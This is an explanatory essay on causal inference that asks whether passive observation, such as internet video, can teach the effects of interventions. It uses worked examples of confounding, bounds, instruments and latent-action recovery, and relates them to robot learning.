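# Whether passive observation can teach the effects of interventions

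## What is the difference between watching an event and causing it?

Causal inference is the study of how to learn from data what would happen if somebody changed something. Watching events can teach a person which ones occur together, but to act well, they also need to know what each action would cause. For example, somebody who had watched a street for years could predict rain quite well from the umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas in a drought would not make it rain.

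How much can a learner find out about the effects of interventions by watching alone? Psychologists have argued over a version of this question for infants, with Albert Michotte emphasizing perception and Jean Piaget emphasizing action. Meltzoff suggests in *Infants' Causal Learning* that the idea of an intervention offers a way past their dispute. The question has since become a practical one for people who train AI systems on video.

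### Seeing and setting

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable X to the value x. P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome y among cases in which X happened to equal x, whereas P(y | do(x)) is the probability y would have if somebody set X to x in every case.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge on the boiler is a good guide to the pressure inside, so P(pressure | needle at zero) describes a cold machine. But breaking the gauge and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change the pressure, so P(pressure | do(needle at zero)) is just P(pressure).

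A *structural causal model* makes this difference exact. It consists of an equation for each variable, specifying what determines it, and a probability distribution over the unobserved inputs. To intervene on X, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations alone. In a model of the espresso machine, heat and water determine the pressure, and the pressure plus some error determines the needle's position. Forcing the needle replaces only the needle's equation. The pressure cannot change, because the needle does not appear in its equation.

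A *confounder* is something that causes both an action and its apparent effect, which makes the two occur together whether or not one causes the other. It can even make the records suggest the opposite of the action's real effect.

### The cook and the sauce

For example, a cook might stir mainly when she senses that a sauce is about to burn. U = 1 means the danger is present that evening, X = 1 means she stirs, and Y = 1 means the sauce burns. The danger is present half the time. She stirs with probability 0.9 if it is present and 0.1 if it is not. On dangerous evenings, the sauce burns with probability 0.4 if she stirs and 0.8 if she doesn't. On safe evenings, those probabilities are 0 and 0.1. So stirring makes burning less likely on both kinds of evening.

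As a structural causal model, the kitchen needs three equations:

U = 1 if a fair coin lands heads, otherwise 0

X = 1 if A < 0.1 + 0.8U, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if B < r(X, U), otherwise 0

Here A and B are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and r(X, U) is whichever of the four burning probabilities applies.

Now suppose that somebody watches, and notes only whether she stirred and whether the sauce burned. Nine in ten of the evenings on which she stirs are dangerous ones, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Of the evenings on which she doesn't stir, one in ten is. The watcher will therefore find:

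P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36

P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Burning is more than twice as common when she stirs as when she doesn't. An observer who mistakenly thought stirring caused the difference would tell her to stop stirring.

Next let a second coin decide. The cook stirs on heads and keeps her hands off on tails, whatever she smells. The coin replaces the equation for X, and the danger is now present on half of the stirred evenings and half of the unstirred ones:

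P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

The sign has reversed. Stirring went with 19 more burnt sauces per hundred evenings, and it actually prevents 25. The same thing in counts, for a thousand evenings under each arrangement:

| | Evenings (cook decides) | Burnt | Evenings (coin decides) | Burnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, stirred | 450 | 180 | 250 | 100 |
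| Danger, unstirred | 50 | 40 | 250 | 200 |
| No danger, stirred | 50 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| No danger, unstirred | 450 | 45 | 250 | 25 |
| **All stirred** | 500 | 180 (36%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| **All unstirred** | 500 | 85 (17%) | 500 | 225 (45%) |

Nothing about sauces or spoons changed between the two halves of the table. In general form, with a sum over the values u of the confounder:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

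P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u)

Both lines use the same burning probabilities and differ only in the weights. The first line, for watching, weights them by how common the danger is among evenings when she chose to stir (or chose not to), while the second, for intervening, weights them by how common it is across all evenings. Because the second line uses the same weights for every x, an action that helps at each value of u must also help overall, so no reversal can occur.

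Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces it to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. In its medical version, a treatment looks right for men and for women, but wrong for a patient whose sex the doctor doesn't know. If sex influences both who takes the treatment and who recovers, just as the danger influences both the stirring and the burning, the doctor should use the second sum to decide.

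Somebody who had recorded U could compute that second sum without touching the spoon. Kaddour and colleagues call this procedure backdoor adjustment. It requires the right records and the right causal assumptions, which here are that the danger influences the stirring and that there is no other confounder. The adjustment achieves *identification*, which means that data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, determine a causal quantity uniquely. If U is not recorded, watching for more evenings will not determine the effect of stirring without further assumptions.

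The 0.36 is still the right number for prediction, so a guest who sees the cook stirring and wants to bet on dinner should use it. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference between forecasting and deciding with a patient named Juanita and the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which thousands of women blamed for their diabetes in an American lawsuit. If Juanita has started on the drug, data on similar people who took it are enough to forecast whether she is likely to develop diabetes. The same data can mislead her if she is deciding whether to start, because people who want the drug might differ in health from those who don't even if nobody took it.

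### Why acting is not always intervening

A cook stirs a sauce on purpose, but her stirring is not ordinarily an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. In the cook's case, whatever sets the stirring must be the only thing that determines it. It must not affect the sauce in any other way, as an order to stir would if the cook took it as a hint to turn down the gas. It must not result from something that affects the sauce separately, which rules out an order from a chef who has smelled scorching. And it must leave the other causes of burning as they were. A coin toss that decides whether she stirs meets these conditions, but the cook's own judgement does not, because she stirs in response to the danger of burning.

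A voluntary action may not meet the conditions for an intervention. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, describes a badly designed clinical trial in which the experimenter freely chooses who gets the drug but, without noticing, lets the patients' health influence his choices. Woodward thinks many everyday actions do meet the conditions. When someone flips a wall switch in an unfamiliar house, for example, their reason for flipping it at that moment usually has no separate effect on the lamp.

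Conversely, an intervention needs no human being. Dawid and Musio discuss a variant of the APOE gene that goes with low cholesterol. Inheritance distributes the variant more or less by lottery, and researchers can exploit the lottery to ask whether low cholesterol raises the risk of cancer. (Strictly, the lottery sets the gene and not the cholesterol, so they need further assumptions to get from one to the other.)

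### Passive learners and interventional data

Whether a learner is passive and whether its data are observational are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A *passive learner* cannot choose what happens in its training data, while an active learner can. *Observational data* record a system in which nobody set the variable of interest independently of its usual causes. *Interventional data* include the results of interventions, whoever made them. Passive and active learners can each have either kind of data.

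| | Observational data | Interventional data |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive learner** | A viewer watches recordings of the cook's ordinary evenings | A student reads a report of a randomised trial |
| **Active learner** | The cook looks back on her own evenings, when she stirred because she smelled trouble | A visitor flips an unfamiliar switch to find out which lamp it controls |

A student reading about a randomized trial chose nothing in it, and she may be reading decades later, but the results are as much causal evidence for her as they were for the doctors, because the doctors assigned the treatment at random. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about scientific papers in general: reading about an experiment does not make its data observational. Meltzoff makes the point about children, who can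 learn from other people's interventions as well as from their own.

The student does depend on the report stating how the doctors assigned the treatment. A film of a person stirring a sauce usually comes with no such statement. If the coin is out of frame, a viewer can't directly tell the evenings when a coin toss decided the stirring from the ordinary ones, and would need another reason to believe that the stirring was independent of the danger.

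The cook, by contrast, has acted thousands of times, but if she remembers only the stirring and the results, she is no better placed than the viewer to judge what stirring does. Dawid and Musio give a similar example of a doctor who tends to give one of two treatments to the patients he considers sicker. If he wrote down what he noticed about each patient, he can adjust for it, but otherwise having chosen the treatments himself doesn't help him.

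### What there is to learn

The question "Can it learn causes by watching?" also has more than one meaning, because a learner might learn different things from the same recordings.

A learner might discover *the effect of a particular action*, for example that stirring this sauce cuts the risk of burning from 0.45 to 0.20. It might learn *an experimentation strategy*, which is a rule for choosing interventions that reveal how an unfamiliar system works. A simple strategy is to decide by coin toss whether to act, then count the outcomes. Or it might learn *a representation that makes later learning faster*, such as a way of encoding the scene that distinguishes the pan, spoon and bubbles from the wallpaper. This representation need not contain any information about what stirring does.

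Passive observation may fail to teach the effect of an action but still teach a way to discover it. If cooks stir a sauce when it is in danger of spoiling, and recordings omit the danger, stirring can look harmful even when it helps. Films of cooks tossing coins to decide how to treat other dishes might teach a viewer to experiment this way, even if none of them shows this sauce. The viewer would then have to run the experiment in a kitchen to learn what stirring does. Lampinen and colleagues ask whether someone could become a scientist by reading only a textbook of past experiments. They conclude that this is possible for a learner that can intervene after training.

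To be useful, a representation only has to leave the learner needing fewer trials or demonstrations of its own, whether or not it embodies any correct belief about causes. It could also help indirectly with estimating the effect itself. A viewer who has learned to see the first signs of scorching can record them and, if the cook goes by those signs alone, adjust for U.

When a robot learns faster after pretraining (a first round of training on general material) on video, the result supports the claim that video teaches useful representations, but it is much weaker evidence that the video taught the robot what its actions do.

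### Video and robots

The question matters for AI because video of people doing things is abundant on the internet, while recordings of a robot's own actions are scarce. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, explains that robot recordings are scarce because they are expensive, safety limits what the robot may try, and each recording fits one body with one set of sensors. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that somebody must also have the hardware and repeatedly reset the scene.

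Much of the online footage resembles the cook's ordinary evenings. People act for reasons the camera doesn't capture, and the files don't record their actions in a form a robot could execute. Some of the footage does show people trying things out to see what happens. General world models predict how a scene will change, sometimes given an action. *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024) argues that these models will have to draw on online video despite these limits, and calls the best way of using it an open question. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as open which factors let everyday internet video transfer to robots.

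Much current practice aims to learn representations. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into usable features and have mainly made the visual part of later robot learning easier. *LUCID* (2026) classes such methods as a supplement to robot data, which remains the bottleneck. According to *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026), engineers who pretrain a robot's control policy on human video and then finetune it on the robot still have to collect robot demonstrations for every new task.

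## Why can observation alone not settle what an intervention would do?

The cook's records misled the viewer because they left out the danger. More footage would not reveal the truth, and an example with two very simple machines proves this.

### Two boxes with the same footage

Each machine is a closed box with two lamps, X and Y, each on (1) or off (0). Every minute, a fair coin U inside the box comes up 1 or 0.

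Common-cause box: X = U and Y = U

Copying box: X = U and Y = X

In the common-cause box, the coin controls both lamps. In the copying box, it controls only X, and a wire from X controls Y. The boxes look identical from outside because in each one, both lamps are on half the time and both are off the other half.

Suppose someone opens each box and fixes lamp X on, which replaces the equation for X with X = 1. In the common-cause box, Y still follows the coin, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5. In the copying box, Y follows X, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1.

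A viewer who has only seen the lamps from outside has the same evidence about both boxes, so any number she works out from it will be wrong for at least one of them. More footage would improve her estimate of how often the lamps are on together, but that frequency is the same for both boxes.

Timing helps a little. If X always lights a moment before Y, the viewer can rule out a box in which Y controls X, but not one in which a common cause controls both lights and the wire to Y is slower.

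Observing a variable between X and Y may not help either. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives two models with a third variable, Z. In the first, X influences Z and Z influences Y. In the second, Y influences Z and Z influences X. If each influenced variable differs from the one influencing it 10% of the time, each of the eight combinations of values is as common in one model as in the other. Yet P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

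A complete lack of association does not by itself show that an intervention would have no effect. In another of their models, half the patients take a drug. Half of those who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't. But the quarter of all patients who neither take the drug nor recover would have recovered if given it, so treating everybody would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4. Researchers often assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption they call faithfulness, and can then infer parts of the causal structure from observational data. This assumption would not help with the two boxes, whose lamps are perfectly associated.

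### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that this kind of ambiguity is the normal case. Following Pearl, they sort questions about a system into three layers. The *observational* layer covers questions such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. The *interventional* layer covers the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. The *counterfactual* layer covers what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

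Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients given a treatment recover, and so do half of those not given it. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. For a patient who took the treatment and died, the probability that she would have survived without it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

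A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every structural causal model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost all structural causal models with finitely many possible states and no causal loops, no layer collapses. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over these models has zero probability of having a collapse, even though models with a collapse exist.

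The copying box is one of these exceptions, but it still requires an experiment. Once the experiment has shown that Y always takes whatever value somebody gives X, we also know what Y would have been on any other occasion. There are no exceptions between the observational and interventional layers. If some recorded variable in the true model affects another, one can build a rival model that produces the same records, in which a hidden common cause determines everything and no recorded variable affects any other. If no recorded variable affects another in the true model, one can add an effect that never appears in the ordinary records, such as the drug's effect on people who don't take it.

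*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the move from a higher layer to a lower one as a kind of projection. A shadow is a similar projection, and many different shapes can cast the same shadow.

The theorem rules out getting the whole interventional layer from observational data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old adage of the field, "no causes in, no causes out", but they warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result. Some of the field's best-known results give conditions under which observational data and a few assumptions do identify an effect.

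The theorem's limit also depends on the kind of data, whoever is learning from it. A student reading about a randomised trial is learning from interventional data. A faster computer and a million more hours of ordinary footage would still leave an engineer with only observational data.

### What the records rule out

Even with no assumptions about confounding, observation narrows the possibilities. Divide the evenings in the kitchen by what the cook actually did. On the evenings when she did x anyway, making her do x would have changed nothing, so those evenings contribute P(x, y), the probability that x and y occurred together. On the other evenings nobody saw what x would have led to. The outcome y might have followed on none of them or on all of them, and they make up 1 − P(x) of the total. Therefore:

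P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

For the boxes, P(X = 1, Y = 1) and P(X = 1) are both 0.5, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.5 and 1. It is 0.5 for the common-cause box and 1 for the copying box.

The economist Charles Manski derived worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990. The econometrics blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains that they come from filling in the outcomes nobody can observe with the lowest and then the highest possible values.

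In the kitchen, the cook stirred on half the evenings. On 18% of evenings she stirred and the sauce burned, and on 8.5% she didn't stir and it burned. So:

0.18 ≤ P(burnt | do(stir)) ≤ 0.68

0.085 ≤ P(burnt | do(no stir)) ≤ 0.585

The effect of stirring therefore lies between 0.18 − 0.585 = −0.405 and 0.68 − 0.085 = 0.595. Stirring might prevent up to 40.5 burnt sauces per hundred evenings or cause up to 59.5. The true effect, −0.25, is inside this interval, but the viewer can't tell even whether it is positive or negative.

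Both ends of the range are possible. Stirring would cause 59.5 burnt sauces if every sauce the cook left alone would have burned with stirring, and every sauce she stirred would have survived without it. Both assumptions are strange, but observation can't rule them out because they concern only outcomes nobody saw.

With a yes-or-no action and a yes-or-no outcome, the interval for the average effect always has width 1, half of the full range from −1 to 1, and contains zero. So without assumptions, observation can rule out some very large effects, but it can never establish that an action has any effect on average.

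A weak assumption can shrink the interval without reducing it to a single number. If the viewer assumes that stirring never burns a sauce that would otherwise have survived, the effect must lie between −0.405 and 0. She now has the right sign, but it comes from the assumption rather than from what she observed.

### Assumptions that identify an effect

Identifying an effect takes assumptions beyond those needed to study associations, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference*. According to Dawid and Musio, the extra assumption is typically that some ingredient is the same whether the system is running by itself or somebody is intervening on it. Observational records cover only the system running by itself, so such assumptions are generally untestable in practice and people have to argue for them case by case.

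Researchers often express the assumptions as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Even a correct diagram may not be enough to determine an intervention's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models in which X affects Y and a hidden common cause affects both. The models have the same diagram and the same observational probabilities, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. The kitchen example also has this diagram if nobody records the danger.

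Pearl's *do-calculus* is a complete method for finding out whether the data determine an effect, given a diagram. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), each of which applies only if certain arrows are missing from the diagram. If some sequence of rules removes every do(x), the resulting formula expresses the effect in terms of observational probabilities. If no sequence does, the diagram and the data do not determine the effect.

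### Adjusting for a common cause

The simplest remedy is to record the confounder. If the cook records the danger, the backdoor adjustment described earlier gives burning rates of 0.20 with stirring and 0.45 without, the same rates as the coin toss gave.

The same sum works with any recorded variables Z in place of the danger, if they meet what Pearl calls the back-door criterion. Z must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, because confounders create false associations through such paths. Z must also not contain any consequence of X. If the viewer adjusted for whether the sauce was smoking ten minutes after the cook stirred it, she would hide part of the stirring's effect. She also needs examples of both actions at each value of Z. If the cook had stirred on every dangerous evening, there would be no record of what happens to a dangerous sauce that nobody stirs.

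The usual problem with video would be that it doesn't record what the cook responded to, such as the smell of the sauce. A visible sign of the danger helps only if it tracks the danger closely enough. Suppose the film shows smoke on 80% of dangerous evenings and 20% of safe ones, and the cook goes by the smell and ignores the smoke. After adjusting for the smoke, the burning rate is 0.33 with stirring and 0.22 without, so stirring still looks harmful.

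### The front-door route

A viewer who can't see the confounder can sometimes still work out an action's effect if she can see how the action works. Suppose stirring now affects burning only by making the sauce less likely to stick to the pan. The sauce sticks on 10% of the evenings when the cook stirs and on 90% of those when she doesn't, whether the evening is dangerous or safe. On dangerous evenings, the probability of burning is 0.8 if the sauce sticks and 0.4 if it doesn't. On safe evenings, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0. The cook chooses when to stir as before.

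The film shows the stirring, the sticking and the burning, but not the danger. The viewer finds these burning rates:

| | Cook stirred | Cook didn't stir |
|---|---|---|
| Sauce stuck | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Sauce didn't stick | 0.36 | 0.04 |

About 40% of stirred sauces burn, compared with 16% of unstirred ones, which makes stirring look harmful. But the viewer can work out the real effect of stirring in two steps.

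She starts with the effect of stirring on sticking. Nothing confounds it, so she can read it straight off the film as 10% against 90%. She then needs the effect of sticking on burning. The danger does confound this one, but only by way of the stirring, since a dangerous evening makes the cook stir and stirring prevents sticking. Adjusting for the stirring is therefore enough. The cook stirs half the time, so:

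P(burnt | do(stuck)) = 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.45

P(burnt | do(not stuck)) = 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.20

Putting the steps together:

P(burnt | do(stir)) = 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.225

P(burnt | do(no stir)) = 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.425

Stirring prevents 20 burnt sauces per hundred evenings, and the viewer worked this out without learning anything about the danger on any particular evening. In general form, where Z is the intermediate variable and x′ runs over the values of X:

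P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

The assumptions are demanding. If stirring also cools the sauce, the formula misses that part of the effect. If a dangerously hot pan makes the sauce stick whatever the cook does, the danger confounds the first step. The camera also has to show the intermediate variable, which here is hidden under the sauce at the bottom of the pan. Many everyday actions work in several ways at once, so footage that meets all these conditions is probably uncommon.

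### Instruments

An *instrument* is a variable that is associated with the action but not with the confounders, and has no effect on the outcome except through the action. In Dawid and Musio's example, researchers encourage randomly chosen students to study. The students still decide how long to study, so their hours are confounded, but the encouragement is not.

In the original kitchen, suppose a bell rings on half the evenings, chosen at random. Without the bell the cook behaves as usual. When she hears it, she stirs on all of the dangerous evenings and half of the safe ones. The bell raises the frequency of stirring from 50% to 75% and lowers the frequency of burning from 26.5% to 22.5%. Dividing one change by the other gives:

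(0.225 − 0.265) / (0.75 − 0.50) = −0.16

This ratio would equal the effect of stirring if that effect were the same every evening, but stirring prevents 40 burnt sauces per hundred dangerous evenings and only 10 per hundred safe ones, with an average of 25 over all evenings. If the bell never stops the cook from stirring when she otherwise would have, an assumption called monotonicity, the ratio is the average effect on the evenings when she stirs only because of the bell. Most of those are safe evenings, because she would usually have stirred on the dangerous ones anyway. Dawid and Musio think the practical relevance of this number is debatable, since the records don't show which cases it applies to.

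Without monotonicity or a constant effect, the instrument only tightens the bounds. The bell has nothing to do with the danger, so P(burnt | do(stir)) must be the same on evenings with and without the bell, and must lie inside the interval for each. The interval is 0.20 to 0.45 with the bell and 0.18 to 0.68 without it, so the probability lies between 0.20 and 0.45. The same calculation for not stirring puts the effect of stirring between −0.385 and 0.365. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* credits Manski with tight bounds of this type and compares them with bounds that require stronger conditions.

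Someone watching real footage would have to find the bell and then justify using it as an instrument. The bell is not a valid instrument if it is a heat alarm, because its ringing is then correlated with the danger, or if it reminds the cook to turn down the gas.

### Choices that are as good as random

Suppose nothing influences both the stirring and the burning. Then, apart from the effect of stirring itself, the food is no more likely to burn on evenings when the cook stirs than on others, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). Experimenters create this condition by tossing a coin to decide when the cook stirs. In a *natural experiment*, something similar happens without an experimenter. For example, if a cook stirs whenever a song on the radio ends, her rule isn't random, but the comparison still works because the timing of the songs is unrelated to the other causes of scorching.

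An extreme case is a variable with no causes inside the system. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) reports that for language models, all three layers take the same form if one conditions only on such a variable. This result depends on the unusual structure of these models, and one has to know that structure to use it.

It is hard to tell from video why somebody acted when they did. A cook who seems to stir at arbitrary moments may be listening to the pan. A viewer can test whether her timing was as good as random by comparing what the video shows just before she stirs with what it shows at other times. If the sauce is usually bubbling harder before she stirs, the timing was not as good as random. If the sauce looks the same, the timing has passed this one test, but she might still be responding to something off camera.

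### Mechanisms that stay the same

Footage from more than one setting can also help, provided the viewer knows what has stayed the same. Suppose that in a second workshop somebody has given lamp X in each of the two boxes its own coin but left the mechanism for Y alone. The lamps in the common-cause box will now match only half the time, while those in the copying box will still always match, so the viewer can tell the boxes apart without touching either.

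Only some changes would help her. If the second workshop had just replaced the coin U with a biased one, the lamps would still always match in both boxes, so footage from there would not help her tell the boxes apart. A change that also rewired lamp Y could mislead her.

The same assumption lets us carry an effect from one place to another. Suppose that, for each type of evening, sauces in a second kitchen burn with the same probabilities as in the first, but only 10% of its evenings are dangerous. The average effect of stirring there is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.13, about half the effect in the first kitchen. Real kitchens on film also differ in their pans, stoves and recipes. Any of these might change the burning probabilities, and then no reweighting of the first kitchen's probabilities will give the right answer.

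### When rival models agree

A viewer does not need to know which model is true if all the models that fit her records agree about the interventions she might make. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, study how she could know that the models agree.

Suppose two models fit the records equally well but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions. On each of those, any observational learner's answer must be wrong according to at least one of the models. Its error rates under the two models therefore add up to at least 40%, so if the less favourable model is the true one, the learner is wrong about at least 20% of the interventions. More observational data can resolve disagreements about situations that haven't come up yet, but not about situations that the system never gets into by itself.

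One example uses pictures of three handwritten digits. One digit is a pointer, which selects the digit on the left if it is below 5 and the one on the right otherwise. The correct label depends on whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures, high digits are reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could get every label right from the colours and ignore the shapes.

Networks trained on as many as 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, because the networks had learned the colours. When one digit in ten had a random colour in training, the error fell to 3%. The networks still learned passively, but their data now included digits whose colour was independent of their size.

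Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure for a learner that can intervene. The learner starts with every candidate model that fits the records, makes an intervention for which some of them predict different results, and discards those whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until no permitted intervention below a chosen cost would separate the remaining models. If the true model was in the starting set, all the remaining models then match its predictions for those interventions. The researchers used this procedure to find out what individual networks had learned to respond to. At one cost limit, it took an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

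The guarantee depends heavily on the candidate models including the correct one. Three more networks were built to use a hidden shortcut that none of the candidates included. When interventions on the networks' internal parts were allowed and the cost limit was raised, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee, with the candidates all agreeing with one another but all wrong. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these cases.

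The paper is a recent preprint, and Khanzadeh and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI to help with the proofs, but the limit on observational learners, at least, is simple enough to check by hand. Their guarantee comes from the stopping rule and doesn't depend on how the interventions are chosen. Choosing them at random also worked, though it took more than eight times the resources. So a passive learner could in principle apply the same test to records of other people's interventions, if there were enough of them and it knew what each person had changed.

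## What can be recovered when the actions are not recorded?

In the examples so far, the viewer could see whether the cook stirred. But much online video leaves out the actions. A recording of a computer game, for example, shows the screen but not the player's keystrokes. A learner then has to work out what people did before it can learn what their actions caused.

### The unseen remote

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The video could look the same whether the television is broken and changing channels by itself or somebody off screen is using a remote control.

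Let o be the current frame, o′ the next frame and a the hidden action. If π(a | o) is the probability that the person with the remote takes action a when the screen shows o, then:

p(o′ | o) = Σ_a p(o′ | o, a) π(a | o)

A learner can estimate the left-hand side by counting. The right-hand side multiplies what each action does by how often the person takes it, and Schur proves that footage of one person doesn't generally determine either factor.

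Suppose the channel changes in half of all minutes. The person may press the button every other minute on average, with each press changing the channel and nothing else changing it. With the same rate of pressing, an unreliable remote and a faulty set could change the channel in 75% of the minutes with a press and 25% of those without, which also averages to half. Or the set may ignore the remote and change channel in half of all minutes regardless. As with the two boxes, more footage wouldn't help distinguish these cases.

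### Comparing several people

Schur's remedy is to use footage of several people, with each person identified. Suppose a person's identity affects the next frame only through what they do. If the channel changes more often for some people than for others, the difference must come from their actions. Identity works much like the instruments described earlier, except that the action is also hidden.

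For example, suppose the channel changes in 90% of minutes with a press and 10% of those without. A father presses the button in 25% of minutes and his daughter in 75%. The learner will see the channel change in 30% of the father's minutes and 70% of the daughter's. But other explanations produce the same two numbers:

| | Change without a press | Change with a press | Father presses | Daughter presses |
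|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10% | 90% | 25% | 75% |
| Weakest possible effect | 30% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Strongest possible effect | 0% | 100% | 30% | 70% |

If there are exactly two actions, the learner can conclude only that one of them makes a change 40 to 100 percentage points more likely than the other.

Schur writes this problem as a matrix factorisation, P = TΠ, with one equation for each current frame. Each column of P gives the probabilities of the next frame for one person. Each column of T gives the probabilities of the next frame after one action. Each column of Π gives how often one person takes each action. The learner can estimate P and needs to find T and Π.

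Many pairs of matrices may fit the data. Schur's method picks the pair with the smallest det(TᵀT), which measures the volume spanned by the columns of T. In the television example, this determinant is the squared difference between the two rates of channel changing. The method therefore attributes no more to the hidden actions than is needed to fit the data. Schur's theorem states that this choice is exactly right if people's habits are diverse enough and the actions' effects are distinct enough.

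With only the father and daughter, the method picks the weakest possible effect, which is wrong. If the data also include a grandmother who never touches the remote and a toddler who presses it constantly, the channel changes in 10% of her minutes and 90% of his, so the weakest possible effect is correct.

With two actions, the diversity condition by definition requires, at every frame, one person who never presses and another who always does. This is much stricter than Schur's description of it as people placing clearly different weights on the actions. If the grandmother pressed least often, but still in 5% of minutes, the method would estimate the rate of change without a press as 14% instead of 10%.

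With three or more actions, nobody has to take the same action every time. For three actions, six people would be enough if each used only two of them, one three times as often as the other, and the six covered every pair in both orders. But for every action, there must still be somebody who never takes it in that situation.

Even when the condition holds, the recovered actions have no names, because swapping two columns of T and the matching rows of Π leaves their product unchanged. The learner can learn that one hidden action usually changes the channel and another rarely does, but not which of them is the button press. The numbering could also differ from frame to frame. Schur shows that a single numbering works everywhere if the effects vary continuously over a connected space of frames and no two actions ever have the same effect. A few examples with recorded actions can then supply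 the names.

### Does internet video meet the conditions?

Unrecorded actions can probably not be recovered very often. Recordings of many people playing the same computer game come closest to allowing it, since the game works the same way for everyone and an account name may identify the player. Home video is harder. If a daughter in the video has an older television that skips channels by itself, and the picture doesn't reveal which set it is, the learner will attribute the skipping to her.

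The theorem allows for unrecorded actions, but the frame must still show anything else that affects both the action and what happens next. Suppose one cook stirs only when she smells burning and another stirs every five minutes. Two films show identical pans, and both cooks stir. The first cook's sauce is more likely to burn, because she stirred after smelling burning. Knowing which cook is stirring therefore helps predict the next frame even when the learner knows the action, which Schur's assumptions rule out.

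The diversity condition is also hard to meet, because people often do the same thing in the same situation. Almost every driver brakes at a red light, so footage may not include any who don't. Schur points out that if the condition fails for only some frames, recovery can still work for the others. The theorem also assumes a known, finite number of actions, which fits the buttons on a remote control better than the continuous movements of an arm. Schur turns the theorem into a training objective, but the paper's results are proofs rather than experiments.

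### Which part of the picture responds?

A learner might first learn a useful representation from video and find out later what its actions do. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) studies when video can provide such a representation. The learner trains an encoder on video to sort frames into a limited number of categories. It then freezes the encoder and learns to act by trial and error, using only the categories.

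Training an encoder on videos without recorded actions provably works if the only noise is independent from frame to frame, like the grain in dark footage. The encoder can be trained by forward modelling, where it helps predict later frames, or by temporal contrastive learning, where it helps judge whether two frames come from the same video. The number of videos needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. The learner still has to try out its actions, but the number of trials no longer depends on how complex the encoder is.

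The guarantee holds only if the videos cover every state the learner could reach, the people in them do not react to the noise, and different states lead to detectably different futures.

*Exogenous noise* is change in the scene that persists over time but does not depend on the agent's action, such as passing traffic. With this kind of noise, video can be exponentially worse than recordings that include the actions. Misra and colleagues give the example of a screen full of identical mazes, with a different player in each. Without the actions, a learner can't tell which maze it will control, so it has to keep track of them all.

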